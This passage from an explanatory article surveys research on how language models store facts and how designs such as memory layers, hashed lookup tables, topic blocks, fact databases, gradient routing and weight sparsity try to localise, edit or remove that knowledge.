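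For $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each, the embeddings need a number of dimensions proportional to $R\log N$. The embedding table therefore has about $NR\log N$ entries, in line with the lower bound for $NR$ facts. The scheme moves the facts from the feed-forward layer into a table that the model already has, but it doesn't save any storage.

To test whether training would find this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough when the embeddings were trained, compared with 512 when they stayed random. They then froze a trained feed-forward layer, invented new facts and calculated embeddings to match. Without further training, the frozen layer answered many of the new questions correctly, which a layer that had memorised the old facts should not have been able to do.

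The models' mistakes also fit this account. When a model had too few dimensions, between 78 and 84 per cent of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as a birthplace instead of an employer, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. Models with random embeddings made this kind of mistake much less often at similar accuracy.

The evidence from real language models is only correlational. On a standard set of facts that the models knew, linear probes on the subject's last token found the right answer 53 to 55 per cent of the time, against 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the models, so earlier layers must have added much of the information, as Meng and colleagues also proposed. Layers have to add it for a name like "Michael Jordan", because neither word's embedding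 can contain facts specific to him.

The theory also suggests why writing out intermediate steps helps. Without them, a model answering three-step questions with ten possible relations at each step could store all 1,000 possible answers in each subject's embedding, or hold the facts in feed-forward layers, which would have to be much wider. If it writes down each intermediate answer, it can read that answer's embedding next, so each embedding needs to store only ten answers.

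### Changing one fact or replacing the layer

A single fact can be edited precisely even when facts share weights efficiently. In the associative memory with 1,000 dimensions, changing one fact means adding $(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})k^{T}$ to the matrix, which alters almost all of the million weights. But when the memory is queried for an unrelated fact, the scores of the old and new answers typically shift by only about 0.03, and those of other answers by about 0.001, compared with a signal of 1.

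When facts share weights efficiently, no weights belong to one fact alone, so a fact can't be removed by cutting out its weights. An editor has to change the output for the fact's key instead, which also affects facts with similar keys, as in the ROME example. In a nearly full layer, right answers outscore wrong ones by smaller margins, so a small disturbance can make a wrong answer score highest.

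One way to avoid these side effects is to rebuild the whole layer. Dugan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors. Its feed-forward layer already stored the facts and was frozen during training. After training, they replaced this layer with one that stored an entirely new set of facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers more than 99 per cent of the time, and its prediction error on the other words rose by about 3 per cent.

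Garcia and colleagues used the same approach to change some of the facts. They scored each method on whether it changed the right answers, kept the others and still worked when they rephrased the prompt. When they changed 10 per cent of the facts, swapping the layer scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods. The new layer has no traces of the old facts, whereas AlphaEdit adds its changes to weights that still contain them.

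This resembles the transplant experiment proposed above for locating an invented tower, but here the researchers put the facts into the layer themselves. They also had the complete list, which they needed to build the replacement. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, and its feed-forward layers probably do other work that a swap would remove along with the facts.

### Loss curvature

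If facts share weights with grammar, arithmetic and reasoning, removing the facts could damage those skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that separate facts from skills, rather than for particular neurons or layers that do.

Curvature measures how sharply the model's prediction error, or loss, rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that matters for one memorised passage can have high curvature for that passage and almost none for anything else, while a direction that many inputs use has moderate curvature for all of them. The shared direction can therefore have the higher average curvature. For example, a curvature of 100 on one passage out of 1,000 and zero on the rest averages 0.1, while a curvature of 1 on every passage averages 1.

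Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature with a method called K-FAC. For each feed-forward matrix $W$, they collected the inputs and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss would respond to a change there. They used the main directions of variation in the inputs, $v_j$, and in the gradients, $u_i$, to split the matrix into pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{T}, \qquad \text{curvature of a piece} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

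Here $C_{ij}$ is the size of the piece, $\mu_j$ is how strong the direction $v_j$ is in the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ is how strong $u_i$ is in the gradients. The researchers kept the pieces with the highest curvature and removed the rest. Each piece can involve every neuron in the layer.

At layer 22 of a version of OLMo 2 with seven billion parameters, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature was 23.1 per cent more active on passages the model could recite than on other text. The tenth with the highest curvature was 26 per cent more active on the other text. Image models showed a similar division after training with random labels on a tenth of the pictures. The models could learn those labels only by memorising them.

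Removing the low-curvature pieces had different effects on different abilities:

| Ability | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | Strongly suppressed |
| Recalling facts without a source | Worse |
| Arithmetic | Worse |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | Preserved |
| Logical reasoning | Preserved, and sometimes better |

After the removal, the model could still understand a question and find the answer when a text contained it, so the removal must have damaged recall from memory more than reading. Performance on each task fell roughly in line with how strongly the task activated the removed pieces.

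Arithmetic is a skill, but it suffered along with factual recall, so the results don't fit a simple division between facts and skills. Merullo and colleagues suggest that both depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use. We would expect the method to separate these directions from widely used ones, because a direction rarely used in the sample will usually have low average curvature. Very common facts could therefore be safer from removal than rare ones, and a rare form of reasoning could be at risk.

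### Facts and other kinds of learning

Recall and reasoning also differ in the activity measured inside a model. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 sets of test questions, some of which mainly required facts and others calculation or inference. The two groups differed systematically in how widely the model spread its attention over the input and in how many of its activations were close to zero.

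Wang and colleagues don't claim that knowledge and reasoning are strictly separate, or that the patterns they measured cause the differences in performance. Longer questions can also score higher on their measure of attention because they contain more words to attend to. Even a perfect separation in activations wouldn't show that the tasks use different weights.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tested the weights more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B on new material. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They added these matrices to all the layers in some runs and to only a quarter of them in others. For each kind of learning, such as new facts or new procedures, they made up 25 items and tested the model on rephrased examples, new applications and similar prompts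 where the new material should not apply.

| New material | Most successful part of the network |
|---|---|
| A new word for a familiar concept | Early layers |
| A fact | Late layers |
| A rule of behaviour | Late layers for the action, middle layers for limiting it to the right situations |
| A causal rule | Middle layers |
| A procedure | Middle layers for new applications, late layers for rejecting incomplete versions |

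Training only the early layers taught the model new words almost as well as training the whole network (97.2 per cent correct compared with 99.7). It also made the model less likely to use the new words where they didn't belong, but 44.3 percentage points worse at applying them in new ways. For facts, training all the layers worked best, with 89.6 per cent correct on direct and rephrased questions and 82.0 per cent on new applications. Most of the differences between regions that Ramnauth and Scassellati had predicted also appeared in other model families.

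This is good evidence that different kinds of learning benefit from changes at different depths. It is weaker evidence that the model already stores its facts in the late layers, because an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the original fact is stored. Late layers may suit new facts because a small change there can directly raise the score of the right answer. Applying a fact in a new way probably requires more of the network, which would explain why training all the layers still worked best.

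## Networks built or trained to keep knowledge in chosen units

Researchers could swap the facts in a feed-forward layer cleanly because they had put those facts there themselves. Some designers of language models try something similar on a larger scale. They choose a unit before training, such as a slot in a table or a row in a database, and set up the training to make knowledge collect there. They then don't have to search the finished network for its memories, but the rest of the network may still learn the same things.

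### A million slots from two short lists

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of slots, each with an explicit, learned key and value. For each token, the layer turns the stream into a query vector, finds the $k$ keys that match it best, and adds up their values, weighted by the strength of the match. A memory layer can be far larger than an ordinary feed-forward layer with almost the same amount of computation, because it uses only a few slots for each token, while the feed-forward layer computes every neuron.

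The expensive part is finding the best keys, because a simple search compares the query with all of them. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, built each key from two halves, taken from two short lists. The query also splits into halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the score of a full key is the sum of two half-scores:

$$q\cdot(c_i, c'_j) = q_1\cdot c_i + q_2\cdot c'_j$$

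Suppose each list has three half-keys, and the layer needs the best two slots out of nine. The half-scores for one query are in the first column and the top row of this invented example, and the other cells are their sums:

| | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| **0.5** | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The layer keeps the best two half-keys from each list and computes the sums for only their four combinations, skipping the other five. The two highest sums are 1.7 and 1.3, and after rescaling, their slots' values get weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The shortcut always finds the same slots as a full search. If a half-key isn't among the best $k$ in its list, $k$ better ones could replace it in any combination and give a higher sum, so no slot that uses it can be among the best $k$.

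With 1,024 half-keys in each list, there are 1,048,576 slots. The layer makes 2,048 comparisons with half-length vectors, which take as much computation as 1,024 full-length ones. If it keeps 32 half-keys from each list, it then has 1,024 sums to check. In total, this takes about a thousand times fewer operations than a full search. Each slot has its own value, but the keys aren't independent, since each slot shares half of its key with about 2,000 others.

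Lample and colleagues trained their models on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory layer had a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 16.0 for an ordinary 24-layer model, and it ran about twice as fast.

### What memory layers gain and cost

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, used product keys in much larger models. They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of slots. The table shows results for models with a 1.3-billion-parameter base and the larger Llama 2. NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, and PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects.

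| Model | Total parameters (billions) | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Memory layers, 1 million slots | 3.4 | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory layers, 64 million slots | 138.7 | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

With the largest memory, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 took ten times as much computation to train. The small model and its memory together had about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2. Memory layers therefore save computation but store facts less densely than ordinary weights do. Moving the slots in and out of a chip's memory is also slow. Berges and colleagues had to write their own software for the lookup, and they expected large-scale commercial use to need substantial further work.

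Slots can't replace the rest of the network. Performance rose as the number of layers using the pool increased to three, but with six it was no better than with one. The gains on factual questions suggest that the slots hold facts, but they don't show how many slots a fact occupies or whether a slot is used for only one fact.

### Updating only the slots a new fact uses

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, came closer to answering this by adding facts to a finished model. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters before they replaced the middle feed-forward layer with a memory of one million slots. The model makes four separate queries per token, each using 32 slots. Training all the slots that a new fact activates still damaged older knowledge, because the model uses some of those slots for general tasks such as predicting grammar.

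They therefore ranked the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. For slot $i$, let $c_i$ be the number of times that the new text uses it and $n_i$ the number of background batches, out of 1,000, that also use it. The score is

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{1000+1}{n_i+1}$$

A slot that accounts for 5 per cent of the lookups scores zero if it appears in every background batch, while one that accounts for 1 per cent but appears in only nine batches scores 0.046. Training updates the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

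The team taught models 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another, each in several wordings, and let at most 500 slots change at a time. They then checked what the models had forgotten on NaturalQuestions:

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 71% |
| Training selected memory slots | 11% |

The models had learned the new facts about equally well. The comparison is not quite even, because the team trained the slots with a different algorithm, which they had found reduced forgetting. When they used it for the other two methods, those models forgot less but also learned less. When all three methods used the same algorithm, training selected slots still caused the least forgetting. Editors such as ROME do much worse, and their damage builds up over successive edits.

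Each fact still involved many slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that a fact's question shared with all its training paraphrases, and typically found 100 to 500. Changing only some of these was enough to teach the model the answer. It took 25 of the 477 shared slots for the question of how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, and 100 of the 193 for the first American-born winner of golf's British Open. These numbers measure what it takes to write a fact into the model, and facts from the original training could be more spread out.

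A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models that had been trained without them. Updating selected slots again caused little forgetting, while training all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its mathematical reasoning. The paper also tested another way of ranking slots, which kept old knowledge better when the new material gave only a weak training signal.

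### Looking up short token sequences

In a memory layer, training determines which inputs lead to which slot, whereas DeepSeek's Engram fixes this in advance. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram as a table of vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. When the model reaches the end of "Princess of Wales", it looks up "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales", whatever text came before the phrase.

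There are about a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, far too many for a table with a row for each. Engram instead uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to turn each sequence into a row number, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. To help distinguish them, it looks up each sequence in eight tables with different hashes and joins the results. Two sequences that share a row in one table will very rarely share a row in all eight.

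The retrieved vector $e$ is the same in every context, so Engram also needs a way to ignore it. It computes a key and a value from $e$, compares the key with the stream $h$, and adds the value to the stream in proportion to a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot \overline{W_K e}}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{contribution} = \alpha\,W_V e$$

The bars show that both vectors are rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gate's value is high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". A short further step mixes in the results from nearby positions.

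Engram slows a model only slightly because the addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics chip is still working on the first layer. With a table of 100 billion parameters stored in ordinary memory, two test models processed text at most 2.8 per cent more slowly.

### How much capacity should go to lookup?

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much of a model should consist of such lookup tables. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused on each token. They moved some of these parameters from experts to the tables, keeping the total size and the computation per token fixed.

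The best models used 20 to 25 per cent of the idle capacity for lookup. In the larger of two test series, with about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which reduced perplexity by about 1.4 per cent. Models that used 60 per cent for lookup did about as well as models without any. Beyond that, the harm from having fewer experts outweighed the benefit of the tables.

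The team then trained two 27-billion-parameter models on the same data, one of which had 5.7 billion parameters in Engram tables instead of additional experts. The model with the tables scored 55.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9 for the other model. Its advantage was smaller on two factual tests, with 50.7 against 48.8 on TriviaQA and 19.4 against 19.2 on PopQA, which covers less familiar facts. If the tables mainly stored facts, the factual tests should have improved most.

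Cheng and colleagues explain this with the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". Earlier research had found that an ordinary model needs about six layers to get from Wales the country to Diana herself. A table that recognises common phrases at once leaves more layers for other work. Consistent with this, the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

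When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables, the trained model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge, which seems too strong. The comparison model answers nearly as many TriviaQA questions without any tables, so the rest of an Engram model could presumably have learned those facts too. Switching off the tables also gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. And if the tables identify a person while later layers supply her birthplace, switching off the tables would ruin recall of the birthplace even though it was stored in the later layers.

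The addresses also limit what the tables can do. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the last three tokens, "Tower is in", fit Tokyo Tower equally well. A row for "Eiffel Tower" could contain the location, but attention would still have to carry it to the end of the prompt. The unit DeepSeek chose therefore seems closer to a name or phrase than to a fact.

Engram is now used in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 196 billion parameters of lookup tables, split between two layers and covering sequences of up to four tokens. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar gated lookup. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compares the DeepSeek and Qwen versions, only one of which mixes in results from nearby positions. In both, the gate suppresses entries that conflict with the context, so a table could contain knowledge that doesn't show in the output.

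### A block for each topic

Topics are much larger units than phrases. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and repeated the split twice more. They gave each topic a block of extra neurons that can be added to a small "anchor" model, which is always in use. A question about the Eiffel Tower might bring in one block for travel, one for European cities and one for Paris. A separate program selects the blocks by comparing the question with the topics.

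During training, a document updates only the blocks for its own topics, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite a rare fact in a narrow block. An anchor with 160 million parameters, using 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion, scored 40.3 per cent on tests of specific knowledge, while an ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 40.9. The same anchor scored 35.7 when it used one general-purpose block of the same size for every question, so most of the gain came from choosing the right blocks.

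The benefit was greatest for rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters improved from 17 to 83 per cent on the atomic numbers of the elements that its training texts mention least. Answering took less than 10 per cent longer, but the additional training used over a trillion tokens.

In some runs, Pouransari and colleagues froze the anchor while training the blocks. The score on specific knowledge still rose from 34.1 to 39.2 per cent. The gain must come from the added blocks, because nothing else could change. Few other results in this field locate knowledge so directly. But the anchor keeps all its earlier knowledge, so a fact can be stored in both the anchor and the blocks.

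They also tested removal in a 410-million-parameter model whose anchor had continued to learn. When they blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched each question, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent could come from the anchor or other blocks. Removing one atomic number this way would also remove everything else in its block, unless a fact had copies under several topics.

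### A row for each fact

The database in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these designs whose unit is a fact in the sense used here. To build it, the researchers used a language model to mark the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which produced 54.6 million rows, each with an entity, a relation and a value. The large memory language model learns to write a query such as "Eiffel Tower, located in" whenever it needs a fact. The database returns "Paris", and the model continues the text.

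To keep the values out of the weights, they left those tokens out of the training loss. If $V$ is the set of positions where the database has supplied the text, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t\notin V}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model still reads "Paris" and uses it to predict later words, but training never rewards it for predicting "Paris" itself.

When the 382-million-parameter model wrote biographies, 31.9 per cent of its factual claims were supported, compared with 14.0 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2 7B. Its general language skills were about as good as the ordinary model's. The method covers only facts that fit into a row, and it requires someone to annotate the whole training text. The queries also make every answer longer.

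Deleting a fact is simple. On TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the rows for 5 per cent of the data. This left the model's other abilities unaffected, and a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model never trained on the deleted data.

Facts about real things were harder to keep out of the weights. On T-REx, a test of filling in a missing word in a factual statement, the model scored 58.1 per cent with the database and 38.5 without it. The score without the database was still about three-quarters of the ordinary model's 52.0. Some of those answers may be guesses, since a name often suggests a nationality and an answer counts as correct if the right word is anywhere among the first five. The annotation probably also missed some facts, which the model would have learned from the text as usual. The model could not have guessed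 or learned facts about the invented authors in these ways.

Like other links from a key to a value, a row works in only one direction unless the system can also search by value. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the rows with an index of passages that state facts and trains the model to find them, so facts no longer have to fit into an entity and a relation.

### Steering knowledge into a region

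The methods so far add a store to the network. Gradient routing instead reserves part of an ordinary network for a chosen subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. For an example $x$, learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, the update to a weight $w$ becomes

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, m_w(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}$$

where the mask $m_w(x)$ is usually 0 or 1. If the subject is virology, a text labelled as virology gets a mask of 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others. The whole network can still process the text, but only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the researchers delete that part.

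Removing virology texts from the training data is a simpler way to prevent a model from learning virology, but no filter finds every relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version of gradient routing, called selective gradient masking, against two filters for biology. One filter removed only articles classified as biology, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of performance on other topics, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

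Its advantage may come from unlabelled texts, because new knowledge tends to be stored in the region that already holds related knowledge. In the study, training on unlabelled biology texts mostly changed the reserved weights, even though it could change others too. This makes sense if the reserved neurons had already learned to respond to biology, because the update to a neuron's output vector is proportional to its activation.

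*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to memorised text. Each document activates its own fixed selection from a pool of "sink" neurons every time it appears in training. The rest of the network is trained on many other texts between repetitions and tends to lose the exact wording, while the document's sinks are better protected. Deleting all the sinks removes much of the memorised text. In models trained on children's stories, deleting them left a high loss on repeated passages that an ordinary model could predict almost perfectly.

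The isolation depends on recognising repetitions. It became less effective when half of the document labels were inconsistent, and it broke down when each document used too large a share of the sinks. The unit here is a text, so a fact stated in many documents could still end up in the shared neurons.

### Fewer connections

Designers can also make a network easier to interpret without choosing which units store which knowledge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, forces most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training has fewer ways to spread a computation across the network.

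The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing the few parts in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace them. This result is clearer than circuit size alone, because a small circuit can look more important than it is when other parts of the network can do the same job.

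Holding weights at zero makes a model less capable, because those weights can't store or compute anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as retaining "some language modeling capability". It also reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have a describable function when tested individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But the same weight can take part in many circuits, and the models were small and made for code or simple stories. It is still unclear whether facts would separate as neatly as these skills.

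### Does the knowledge stay where it was put?

The choice of unit determines what else an editor disturbs. To remove only the Eiffel Tower's location, someone would have to do the following:

| Unit | How the model reaches it | What to change | What else is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | The last few tokens of the text | The table rows for "Eiffel Tower" | Everything else about the tower, and phrases that share a row |
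| Learned slot | The best match for a query | Dozens of slots or more | Other facts that use the same slots |
| Topic block | The topic of the question | Part of a block, or all of it | Other facts about the same topic |
| Database row | An entity and a relation | One row | Nothing else in the database |
| Reserved region | The label of the training text | The whole region | The rest of the subject |

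The row is the most precise unit, but a fact can still be stored outside it. Leaving "Paris" out of the loss in one sentence doesn't stop the network from learning it from another sentence where the annotation missed it. A frozen anchor can't learn anything new, but it may already contain the fact. Routing gradients prevents labelled text from updating the other weights, but unlabelled text can still update them. In each case the designer controls where some of the training signal goes, and the fact can enter through the rest.

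Switching a unit off is therefore only a first test, because it can overstate or understate how much the unit stores. Engram seems to contain most of the model's facts partly because the rest of the model relies on it, while some facts seem to remain outside the database partly because their answers are easy to guess. A more informative test is to compare the model whose unit is off with one that never saw the material, as TOFU does, and then train both on a little of it. If the first model relearns faster, some of the knowledge probably survived outside the unit, as in Hinton and colleagues' network, which partly recovered words it hadn't practised.
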